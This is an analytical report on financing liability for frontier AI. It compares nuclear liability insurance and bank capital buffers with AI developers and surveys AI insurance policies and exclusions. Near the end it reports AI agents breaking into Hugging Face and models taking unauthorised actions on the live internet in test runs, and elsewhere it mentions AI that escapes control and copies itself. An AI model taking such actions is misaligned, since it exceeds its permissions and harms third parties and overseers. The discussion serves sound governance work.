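No American nuclear accident has cost more than the operator's policy could pay. Arceneaux and colleagues report that by the end of 2018, insurers had spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents, mostly under policies the Act requires. About $371 million of this went on investigating and contesting claims, which leaves about $151 million, or 29%, for claimants. That share is lower than the 42% Shavell cites for the tort system as a whole. This is partly because insurers spent $291 million on ten class actions, most of which they maintain had no legal basis.

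The largest payments followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours. They advanced money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Insurers also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid $42 million to claimants and $29 million in expenses. The total of $71 million was about half of the $140 million available under the policy.

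The Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost far more. A tsunami cut the power to the Japanese plant, and three reactors overheated and melted to some degree. The Congressional Research Service, citing media reports, puts the damage to the public above $90 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues give a figure above $200 billion, but theirs includes replacement electricity and damage to reputations. For an accident at three American reactors, the Congressional Research Service calculates a liability cap of $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. That is about half the lower Fukushima estimate.

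American plant operators have estimated the cost of their own worst accidents when applying to renew their licences. These estimates range from about $6 billion to $57 billion, and the highest is three and a half times the $16.3 billion cap for one reactor.

Japan did not cap the compensation that Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, had to pay. But the law had required only about $1.1 billion in private funds, so the government supported TEPCO with bonds worth about $60 billion, and other nuclear operators also contributed. Weil's plan would likewise not cap AI developers' liability. Fukushima suggests that unlimited liability does little to ensure that victims are paid unless the compulsory cover is also large.

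### Does the cap subsidise nuclear power?

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing for the risk above it. Supporters reply that the system gives victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Both can be true, because taxpayers may bear a large risk for decades before an accident costs them anything.

The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of a rare accident. The costliest accident in the operators' estimates would exceed the cap by about $40 billion. If, for illustration, each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident every year, the expected uncovered cost would be about $400,000 per reactor a year. At a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would be $4 million. Operators of single-reactor plants paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, so the subsidy could be well below what they pay for insurance or several times as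 much. The United States has never had an accident of this size, so the subsidy can't be determined from experience.

The cap accounts for only part of this sum, since bankruptcy would limit what an operator paid even without the Act. But the Act also protects assets the operator does have. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and its only reactor causes $16.3 billion of harm. Without the Act, victims could bankrupt it. Under the Act, its insurers pay $500 million, it owes $166 million, and the owners of the other reactors pay the rest.

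About 97% of the money for the largest nuclear accident comes from equal payments, whichever operator was at fault. A careless operator may therefore owe the public far less than it could afford, which counts against Trout's argument that a cap need not make developers less careful. But Trout would have the developer insure its own liability up to the cap, so its premium could reflect its own risk.

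A nuclear operator has other reasons to be careful, above all that it could lose its plant in an accident. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid on claims from the public. After the accident, the NRC worried that operators might be unable to afford such a clean-up, so it made them carry property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site. An AI developer may have less of its own property at stake, because its data centres would still work if its model helped someone release a pathogen.

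### How insurers and rival operators watch the plants

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only pool that sells nuclear liability insurance in the United States. It had 23 member companies in 2019, each of which takes a fixed share of the premiums and losses. Its engineers inspect plants, recommend ways to reduce risk and collect information for setting premiums, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. The NRC and the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), also inspect the plants.

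There have been too few nuclear accidents for ANI to calculate premiums from past losses, so its underwriters rely on judgement. They consider the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. A plant with a good record on radioactive releases, unusual events and compliance gets a discount, and one with a bad record pays extra.

Nuclear liability premiums probably do little by themselves to make operators more careful. Size and location usually affect the price most, and an operator can hardly change either once the plant exists. The premiums are also so small that a 20% discount on the average for a single-reactor site would save about $220,000 a year, which would not pay for much safety equipment.

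ANI also puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, and ten years later it refunds some of that money if claims have been low. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so an operator that becomes safer shares the benefit with all the others.

Operators have stronger reasons to watch one another. They share the cost of a large accident, and they both own and are insured by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual. NEIL provides the property insurance that the NRC requires, and in 2019 it carried 27% of ANI's liability risk. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* reports that NEIL has a loss-prevention department supported by nuclear engineers. If NEIL runs short of money, it can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium,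 though it has never made such a demand. Members must have an investment-grade credit rating or post collateral to ensure that they could pay it.

Trout notes that NEIL also requires its members to join INPO, which inspects plants, spreads good practice and has sometimes forced changes in management. In one case, which Trout takes from a 1996 book by J. V. Rees, a utility ignored INPO's warnings until INPO shared them with the utility's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout attributes INPO's influence to peer pressure, the constant threat of stricter regulation and the knowledge that an accident at one plant would damage public trust in all of them.

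Every American plant deals with ANI, INPO and the NRC at the same time, and nearly all have dealt with NEIL too. The industry's safety record therefore cannot show how much the insurers contributed to it.

### Trout's case for the precedent

Trout argues that frontier AI resembles nuclear power in the 1950s. The risks were large and uncertain, and insurers had no history of accidents to learn from, so they studied how an accident might happen and sent engineers to look for weaknesses. He expects insurers to do the same for AI.

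He also thinks that a pool would have more reason to promote safety than insurers that compete with each other. An insurer that pays for safety research or lobbies for stricter rules also helps its competitors, so it has less reason to do either. A pool without competitors would keep more of the benefit, and it could give developers unwelcome advice without fear of losing them to another insurer. The potential losses from AI are so large that insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money anyway.

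In his later study, Trout points out that nuclear insurance has been profitable and concludes that insurers appear to price the risk they bear successfully. Profits show that insurers have charged enough so far, but they are weak evidence of accurate pricing, because serious accidents are so rare that the record might look the same if the true risk were twice as high. Trout acknowledges that policy limits protect insurers from catastrophic losses. A $500 million policy covers less than 1% of the cost of the most expensive accident in the operators' estimates.

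The comparison with the 1950s also implies a large role for government, since private money took 25 years to replace the government's original promise of coverage. Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) proposes a government-backed scheme for AI, similar to Price-Anderson. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme but introduce it in stages. CSIS also wants a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers lack the loss data they need to set prices.

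### How far the comparison holds

The legal parts of the nuclear system should carry over to AI fairly well. Congress could make insurance a condition of a licence, let victims claim compensation from a single party, and spare them from having to prove negligence after a severe accident. The financial parts are harder to copy because they depend on features of nuclear power that AI mostly lacks.

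Insurers consider the number of American reactors small for spreading the risk of a catastrophe, and far fewer companies train frontier models. Five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion that reactor owners have promised. Developers may also be less willing to help one another. A utility loses little by telling another how it prevented a fault, but a developer that explains a safety problem might reveal something valuable about its next model. Still, developers all depend on public trust, so a body like INPO could work if the government threatened stricter regulation.

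**Fixed sites.** American Nuclear Insurers can estimate the possible damage partly by counting the people and property near a reactor. An AI developer's location is much less informative, because its model can run in several data centres and serve customers around the world. The insurer would need to know who uses the model and what it can do on their behalf, both of which could change during the policy year. If the developer published the weights, the insurer could no longer find this out, and the developer could no longer withdraw the model at the insurer's request.

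The damage from a nuclear accident is easier to bound than the damage from AI. Radioactive contamination can spread a long way but does not reproduce, whereas an AI system that escaped its developer's control might copy itself. Operators can estimate the cost of a plant's worst accident, but nobody has a comparable figure for a frontier model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) nevertheless considers nuclear energy the closest parallel among the industries it examines. It acknowledges the criticism that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, have clear physical constraints and cause discrete catastrophes, and replies that its comparison is with power stations. This only partly answers the criticism, because a power station also has physical limits and a meltdown is also a discrete event.

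Nuclear engineering is more settled than AI engineering. A reactor may run for decades, and operators and the NRC have built detailed models of how each plant could fail. AI developers replace their leading models within months and cannot fully explain how any of them works, so an insurer might finish assessing a model shortly before it is replaced. An assessment of the developer's security, testing procedures and response to earlier incidents could stay useful for longer, because these change more slowly.

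**An expert licensing agency.** Nuclear insurers have never had to supervise safety alone, because the NRC also licenses and inspects the plants. No American agency has similar authority over frontier developers, so an AI insurer would have to do more of the supervision itself. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify developers' safety practices. They also cite research on Japan before Fukushima, which found that the oversight system let people follow formal procedures while ignoring uncomfortable facts. An AI agency would need the expertise to challenge what developers tell it.

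Harm from AI may sometimes be easier to trace than harm from radiation. If a model breaks into a company's network, investigators could identify it from computer logs more reliably than a doctor could link a cancer to a particular release of radiation. But if a terrorist consulted several models and ordinary reference works, a court would struggle to decide which of them made the attack possible.

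The law would also have to define the events a policy covers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity require. Such disputes still arise in nuclear law, although its subject is narrower. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an award of nearly $1 billion under state nuisance law for harm that fell outside the Price-Anderson Act's definition of a nuclear incident. Insurers fear more such claims.

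Nuclear policies cover accidents that result from theft or sabotage. Kierans and colleagues note that operators are liable for harm by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures, and argue that AI companies should also remain responsible when others misuse their systems. The principle could carry over, but it would apply far more often to AI, because a nuclear plant keeps almost everyone away from its fuel, while an AI developer sells access to the public and has to distinguish dangerous users from millions of harmless ones.

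**An AI fault could cause losses in many places at once.** Most reactor accidents affect one site, so ANI can collect premiums from all the others while it pays the claims. A fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of businesses on the same day, and several developers might have the same fault if they used similar methods or software. ANI faced a comparable problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because terrorists might strike several plants at once. Some members left the pool, and ANI replaced its separate policy limits for terrorism with one limit that the whole industry had to share. It restored the separate limits only after the government agreed to reinsure the risk.

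## What would a bank-style capital buffer do in an AI company?

Bank owners have to put money into the business before any loss occurs and leave it there, whereas reactor owners promise to pay after an accident. A government could in principle require this kind of capital buffer from a frontier developer that nobody would insure, because the buffer doesn't depend on an insurer. But bank capital is not cash set aside for emergencies, and a rule copied directly from banking would require almost nothing of many AI start-ups.

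### How bank capital works

A bank mostly lends out other people's money. Suppose a bank has made $100 million of home loans and $100 million of business loans. Depositors and other lenders provided $189.5 million of this, and the bank's owners provided the other $10.5 million by buying shares and leaving past profits in the bank. The owners' part, called equity, is the main form of bank capital, and the bank has lent it out along with the rest.

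When borrowers default, the owners lose first. If the bank loses $4 million on its loans, its equity falls to $6.5 million and depositors lose nothing. If it loses $15 million, the owners lose their entire stake and the bank is $4.5 million short of what it owes. Government deposit insurance may have to fill that gap, which is one reason governments require capital.

Regulators decide how much equity a bank needs by weighting its assets for risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives the main American weights: 0% for government bonds, 50% for most home loans and 100% for most business loans. The bank in the example therefore has risk-weighted assets of

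*50% × $100 million + 100% × $100 million = $150 million*.

It needs common equity worth at least 4.5% of that sum, plus another 2.5% if it wants to pay dividends without restriction. The two add up to 7%, or $10.5 million. (Other tests, which also count preferred shares and some long-term debt, require a further layer that the example leaves out.)

A $4 million loss would take the bank below the 4.5% minimum, and regulators would step in while it was still solvent. They would stop it paying dividends, restrict its growth and give it 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital. If its equity fell to 2% of its total assets, they could take it over and sell it.

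Risk weights can be wrong, and banks have a reason to look for the errors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they bought highly rated mortgage securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight. The securities then lost far more than expected. Regulators therefore also set a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 4% of total assets, however safe those assets appear. For the bank in the example, that is $8 million, so the $10.5 million risk-based requirement determines how much capital it needs. If the bank moved all its money into securities weighted 20%, the risk-based requirement would drop to $2.8 million, while the leverage ratio would still require $8 million.

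### Does more capital make banks more careful?

*Courting Crisis* (Kress 2026) gives the usual argument for capital, that shareholders stand to lose more when they supply more of a bank's money. In Shavell's model of the judgment-proof firm, this is equivalent to increasing the firm's assets. But shareholders also want a return on the extra money, and a bank can raise its return by making riskier loans.

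*Has regulatory capital made banks safer?* (Dautović, 2019) studied large European banks as regulators gradually raised their capital requirements. The banks increased their equity, which made them better able to absorb losses, but they also shifted towards riskier assets. The two effects roughly offset each other, and the paper found no statistically significant change in the banks' probability of default.

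Banks can also meet a new requirement without adding as much capital as regulators intended. Most hold more than the minimum. Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital*, compared euro-area banks on either side of the threshold at which regulators impose an extra buffer, and found that banks offset about half of the increase by cutting this voluntary cushion. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, examined a 2011 exercise that raised requirements for some European banks. They found that these banks exploited their discretion in calculating their capital, so some of the reported improvement may not have been real.

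The evidence that capital absorbs losses is much stronger than the evidence that it makes bankers cautious. *Critique of bank capital regulation* (2025) accepts that higher requirements reduce moral hazard, but warns that they may also change the risks banks choose and push lending towards less regulated firms. These findings are only a rough guide to AI because they concern fairly small increases in capital requirements at firms that already had such requirements and supervisors, whereas an AI developer might go from no reserve to one worth more than the rest of the company.

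### Why a developer could pass a bank's test and still be unable to pay

Suppose a start-up has raised $10 billion by selling shares, has no debts, and has spent most of the money on computing and salaries. Its equity equals 100% of its remaining assets, however accountants value them, compared with about 5% for the bank in the example. The start-up would pass any bank capital test, even though it might have very little that victims could collect.

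Trout points out that AI start-ups mostly own intangible assets, such as algorithms and brands, or depend on what their staff know. These are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements, and a model that has just caused a disaster may be worth very little. Accounts can also overstate a company's capital, even at a bank. Kress explains that Silicon Valley Bank reported healthy capital in 2023 because accounting rules let it ignore losses on bonds it said it would hold to maturity. An AI developer's accounts could mislead a regulator even more, because its main assets have no market price.

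A bank's possible losses also have a rough limit. The bank in the example cannot lose more than $200 million on $200 million of loans, and any shortfall would fall mostly on depositors and other lenders who chose to deal with it. A regulator can learn almost nothing from an AI developer's assets about how much harm its models could do, and the people harmed may never have heard of the company.

Loans tend to go bad over months, so regulators can also use a bank's shrinking equity as a warning before the bank fails, whereas an AI developer's accounts might look excellent the day before a catastrophe. A rule that restricted training runs when a developer's capital fell would apply to companies running out of money, which are not necessarily the ones with the most dangerous models.

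A useful requirement for AI companies would therefore have to cover the assets a company holds as well as how it raises money. The owners would pay for a reserve of assets that are easy to sell, such as government bonds, and the company could spend it only on compensation for harm.

### Keeping other creditors away from the reserve

People whom an AI system might harm in three years' time cannot demand collateral from the developer in advance, as a lender can, because nobody knows who they are yet. If the developer goes bankrupt, lenders with collateral take what they are owed from it, and victims generally share what is left of the developer's assets with suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

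A reserve could fail to compensate victims if lenders have a prior claim on it. Suppose a developer holds a reserve of $20 billion in bonds and has data centres that cost $30 billion. It owes $40 billion to lenders whose security covers everything it owns, including the bonds. Its model then causes $20 billion of harm, which the reserve is just large enough to cover. In the bankruptcy, the data centres sell for half their cost, so the company's assets raise $35 billion. The lenders take all of it, and the victims receive nothing.

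The law could prevent this by ring-fencing the reserve, which means legally separating it from the company's other property. The developer would put the bonds in a trust that could pay only victims, much as the standby trusts for hazardous waste sites keep clean-up money away from other creditors. The developer could receive the interest, but would need the regulator's permission to withdraw anything else. The victims in the example would then receive their $20 billion, and the lenders $15 billion from the data centres.

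Lenders would anticipate the difference and probably charge more or lend less, which is part of the cost of the requirement. The issue will matter more as developers borrow more. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists debt, private credit and special-purpose vehicles among the ways that companies pay for AI infrastructure. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up, for example, to own one data centre and borrow against it. People harmed by a developer's model would usually have no claim on that company's assets, even if the developer was using the data centre at the time.

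Trout adds that a large liability might itself cause a company's backers to rush to pull out. OpenAI's backers, for example, could collect collateral and try to sell their shares, and a forced sale could bankrupt the company and leave victims without full compensation.

Congress could instead let victims claim ahead of secured lenders, without requiring a separate reserve. In the example, the victims would take $20 billion of the $35 billion, and lenders would have a reason to ask about safety before lending. This would avoid tying up money in bonds, but it would not help the victims of a start-up that owned little to sell. It might also encourage developers to move their data centres into special-purpose vehicles.

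### What a $20 billion reserve would cost

A reserve is costly mainly because investors expect a higher return than safe bonds pay. Suppose shareholders in an AI company want 12% a year and government bonds pay 4%. A $20 billion reserve held in those bonds would earn $800 million a year, which is $1.6 billion less than the $2.4 billion shareholders want. The company would have to make up that shortfall every year. These rates are illustrative, and the cost changes in proportion to the gap between them.

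This calculation probably overstates the cost. Shareholders want 12% because an AI business is risky, but the bonds in the trust are safe unless an accident happens. If the chance of losing the whole reserve is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is $200 million. Well-informed investors might then accept a return only a little above 5% on that part of their money, which would reduce the cost to a few hundred million dollars a year. A $20 billion insurance policy against the same risk would cost about the same, before the insurer's expenses and profit, and the developer would not have to raise $20 billion first.

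Economists have a similar disagreement about banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) calls capital a relatively expensive source of funding. But *Do capital requirements and their international differences affect banks' profitability?* (Buchholz, Loeffler and Sigel, 2025) found no evidence that higher requirements reduced profits at American and European banks between 2019 and 2024. SUERF's summary of this research, *The relationship between capital requirements and bank profitability*, suggests one reason is that a bank with more capital is less likely to default, so it may be able to borrow more cheaply.

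An AI developer would probably benefit less from this effect. If the trust keeps the reserve out of lenders' reach, they have little reason to charge less interest because of it. Start-up investors also want rapid growth, so a company that still loses money might struggle to raise money from them to hold in bonds. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could not afford even the low estimate.

The developer might try to borrow the $20 billion instead. Victims would receive the same amount, as long as the lender had no claim on the trust. But the owners would have contributed none of the money, so an accident would cost them no more than before. The lender would bear the extra loss and would have to worry about safety in their place. Bank regulators require owners to supply the core of a bank's capital, and an AI rule meant to make owners careful would need to do the same.

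A developer could also fill the reserve with cash it already had. If it held $15 billion for other purposes and moved all of it into the trust, it would have to raise only $5 billion. Victims would gain a secure claim to the whole $20 billion, but the owners would have only $5 billion more to lose. The response Albertazzi and colleagues found at banks suggests that a regulator should expect something like this.

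### Would founders behave differently?

The firm in the earlier example, with $10 billion of assets, refused to spend $200 million a year to halve its risk of a $100 billion accident. If its owners added a $20 billion reserve, it would have $30 billion to lose, still less than the $40 billion at which the precaution pays for itself. With an $80 billion reserve, the precaution would reduce the owners' expected losses by $450 million a year, which is more than it costs, so they would accept it.

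One advantage of a reserve over insurance is that owners benefit from a precaution even if no outsider can observe it, because their own money is at risk. But a reserve doesn't correct owners who underestimate the danger.

Trout doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident, though he presents this as an intuition, not a finding. He argues that the simple model of a judgment-proof firm leaves out most of what drives these companies. They are racing for a market that investors expect to be enormous. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in March 2025, after a year in which its revenue was $3.7 billion. The companies' leaders also seem to believe that whoever builds artificial general intelligence first may decide humanity's future.

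Trout's intuition is persuasive for precautions that slow a company down. If the $200 million precaution also delayed a new model, and the firm expected the delay to cost it $1 billion in lost business, even the $80 billion reserve would not change its decision. But with $20 billion more at stake, halving the risk would be worth an extra $100 million a year to the firm, so it should be willing to spend up to that much more on security or testing that did not delay a release.

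Most of the money would come from investors other than the founders, and anyone asked to supply $20 billion that a single accident could wipe out has a good reason to question the founders about safety first. How much this helps depends on whether those investors can overrule a founder. The banks in Dautović's study are also a warning, since a developer that has to earn a return on a large idle reserve might release products faster.

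### What could replace risk weights?

A fixed capital requirement would be the same for a developer of simple chatbots as for one whose agents run power grids. Bank capital rules avoid this problem by weighting assets by risk, and a few people have suggested equivalents for AI.

A former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI has proposed making developers hold reserves in proportion to their revenue. His illustrative percentages rise with the model's risk: 1–3% for narrow systems whose output is mostly provable, 5–10% for general models that have passed outside testing, and 20–35% or more for highly capable systems that nobody can verify. This would give developers a financial reason to make their models easier to check, but revenue is a poor measure of possible harm. At 35%, a company with $30 billion in revenue would hold $10.5 billion, while a start-up with $100 million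 in revenue from an equally dangerous model would hold $35 million.

Training compute is easy to measure but, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned, a poor guide to danger. A regulator could look at capabilities instead, as the EU's AI Act does when it singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that one reading of the Act would put any of the most advanced models in this category, even one with nearly perfect safeguards. The paper rejects that reading and argues that a model must also pose an actual systemic risk. If a developer's required reserve depended on capability alone, making a powerful model safer would not reduce it.

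Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, combines several factors in a score that he calls effective compute-at-risk:

*score = training compute × autonomy × reach*.

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with a compute figure of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 has a score of 40. If the developer keeps the same model in a closed test environment, with a reach of 0.01, the score falls to 0.8. Mehta recognises that this may be too low, because reach can grow quickly once a developer connects a model to other systems, so he would set a minimum reach for any very capable model. The failed containment in the Hugging Face breach is evidence for his view.

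Even a good score would only rank models by risk. A regulator would still have to decide how many dollars of reserves each point requires. Bank regulators can check a 50% weight on home loans against past defaults. AI regulators have no such record for catastrophes, so they might rank two developers correctly and still require both to hold only a tenth of the reserves they need.

Developers would also try to lower their scores without lowering the risk. Mehta calls this the most structurally important way his scheme could fail, and says that banks do the same by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. The international Basel rules limit this by preventing a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Mehta suggests a comparable standard method for AI, with outside audits and penalties for misreporting. But according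 to Kress, American regulators' March 2026 proposals omit the Basel floor and would let a bank use the standard method for market risk whenever its own model gives a higher capital requirement.

### Buffers made of limits instead of money

Mehta borrows the structure of the Basel rules but uses his score to set tighter controls rather than a financial reserve. To meet its "buffer", a developer with a risky model might have to isolate the model from networks, restrict the tools it can use, slow its deployment or pay for more independent audits. The scheme covers the systems that developers use internally, which Mehta considers less regulated than the products they sell.

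Two other measures would help determine the controls. The first is the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count in full if the testers can examine the model's internals, but count as 200 if they use an ordinary public connection. The second is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with little testing or inconsistent behaviour would face stricter limits.

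Unlike a cash reserve, such limits apply directly to the system that might cause harm, and they bind a founder who would willingly risk $80 billion. But they provide no money for victims, and they require a regulator to judge what is safe, a judgment that financial requirements were partly meant to avoid.

Mehta acknowledges that AI developers differ from banks in important ways. Nobody can audit a model's capabilities the way an accountant audits a balance sheet, and no market constantly reprices a developer's risk. Once a dangerous system has spread, no one can do the equivalent of a central bank lending to a failing bank. He also acknowledges that ratios and tiers might create false confidence if they are based on guesses, and proposes testing the measures in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them.

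He would also tighten the limits when AI capabilities are advancing fast and relax them when progress slows. Basel includes a similar idea, a buffer that regulators can raise when lending seems to be growing dangerously fast. The Congressional Research Service reports that American regulators may set it as high as 2.5% but have always left it at zero. The permanent requirements have also proved vulnerable to pressure for cuts. The March 2026 proposals would reduce the core capital required of the largest American banks by nearly $88 billion, and those banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of the year. AI companies would put the same pressure on their regulator to release their reserves, and their case would grow stronger with each year that passed without a catastrophe.

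## What will private insurers cover, and at what price?

Instead of holding billions of dollars in reserve, a developer could pay an insurer to bear the risk. Insurers already cover many of the ordinary losses that AI causes. They offer very little cover for catastrophes, and since 2025 many have obtained permission to withdraw some of the ordinary cover.

### What existing policies cover

Trout describes the three kinds of policy that matter most to AI developers. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay when a customer sues because a product gave wrong information, put a bug into code or made a payment it should not have. Some of these policies also cover copyright claims. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury and physical property damage, so it might pay if an AI agent built into a machine hurt someone. Cyber insurance might pay if a carelessly built agent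 created a security hole or made a data breach worse, though Trout considers this unusual. Large customers rarely buy from a developer that lacks general liability and cyber cover.

Few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover because the general wording may include AI losses that nobody considered when setting the price. Insurance brokers told Trout they expect developers' and customers' existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, including false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. An insurer could dispute this, but courts usually read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

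Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude some catastrophic risks, namely war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a hostile government used an AI model to shut down a power grid, an insurer could cite both the war and infrastructure exclusions. He expects insurers to exclude chemical and biological harm too, unless the law prohibits it.

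Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. In Trout's example, a technology company has a limit of $5 million per claim. If a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. Even if no exclusion applied, a catastrophe would therefore use up most policies almost immediately.

### Exclusions since 2025

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2025. The one for general liability took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among the insurers that have asked state regulators to approve such exclusions. Citing the news site The Information, CSIS reports that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests by April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance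 Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026.

Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it could refuse to pay merely because the person suing alleged that AI was used. Other insurers still cover AI losses, but only up to a small part of the policy's overall limit.

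AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the AI exclusion it filed, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of such exclusions so far as limited. Bloomberg Law advises companies to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or intellectual property, which an insurer might apply to an AI claim.

CSIS also reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compares 14 types of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded and only 13 are fully available. These figures overstate the gap, because a company needs only one policy to cover each type of loss. An employment policy, for example, isn't meant to cover a factory fire. But CSIS adds that some of the risks fall outside all eight kinds of insurance.

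### New policies for AI

Specialist insurers have begun to sell cover that mentions AI explicitly. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla, backed by Lloyd's of London syndicates, covers false output, poor performance and breaches of regulations up to $25 million per customer. Testudo has insured companies against lawsuits over their use of generative AI since January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers cover of up to $50 million. CFC, a larger insurer, wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026.

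Such policies can also have gaps. Bloomberg Law found that some cover a model only if the customer declared it in advance and uses it for the declared purpose. That suits a bank with one mortgage-screening tool better than a developer that replaces its models every few months. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Nobody can fully explain a frontier model, so this exclusion could remove most of a developer's coverage.

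The amounts insured are also small. AIUC offers $50 million in coverage, a twentieth of the $1 billion at which American state laws classify an AI accident as a catastrophe.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the insurance broker Aon. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a copy of that report, one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Everyone the newspaper asked agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that supply AI models.

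Anthropic has already faced a claim larger than its insurance. In 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. It paid $300 million that year and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not pay the whole settlement. EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much Anthropic is paying from its own funds.

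Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October as part of its application to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company also says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, because the market is "nascent and evolving".

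Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is not an estimate of what insurers would offer. It is still somewhat credible because Aon, which is paid to find cover for such companies, said much the same a year earlier.

Developers' contracts affect how much insurance they need. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. Sellers reports that Anthropic has promised some parties unlimited compensation, which no insurer would match. Neither kind of contract affects claims by people who never signed one, and they would probably be most of the victims of a catastrophe.

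Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, as Microsoft, Meta and Google did for some of their cyber risks. Anthropic could fund one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it could now pay a $20 billion claim without asking investors for money. Trout could not assume this from the 2025 accounts. But thezvi also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and no law requires the company to keep any of the $131 billion for victims.

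### After the summer's break-ins

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Meta reported a similar incident in August, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

CSIS says insurers reacted to the break-ins with exclusions. Its main evidence is that ISO confirmed it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, but ISO confirmed this on 10 July, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and 11 days before OpenAI admitted its part in it. Insurers were therefore already pulling back from covering AI agents, and it is too early to tell how much the break-ins sped this up.

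The incidents also exposed an ambiguity in some cyber and technology policies, which refer to the actions of a "user". If that word means an employee or contractor, an insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does. AIUC estimated in a July report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is unpriced silent cover. AIUC sells explicit cover, so it benefits from drawing attention to the gap, but Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, reached a similar view of general liability insurance in February.

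### How an insurer builds a premium

A premium has to cover the insurer's expected claims and running costs. It also includes a margin in case the insurer has underestimated the risk, and a return for the investors whose capital would pay for a year of unusually high claims.

Suppose an insurer sells policies to 1,000 businesses that use AI. Each policy pays up to $10 million, and the insurer thinks that each business has a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. The expected loss is $100,000 per policy. Staff, brokers and claims handling cost another $50,000. (These sums, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.)

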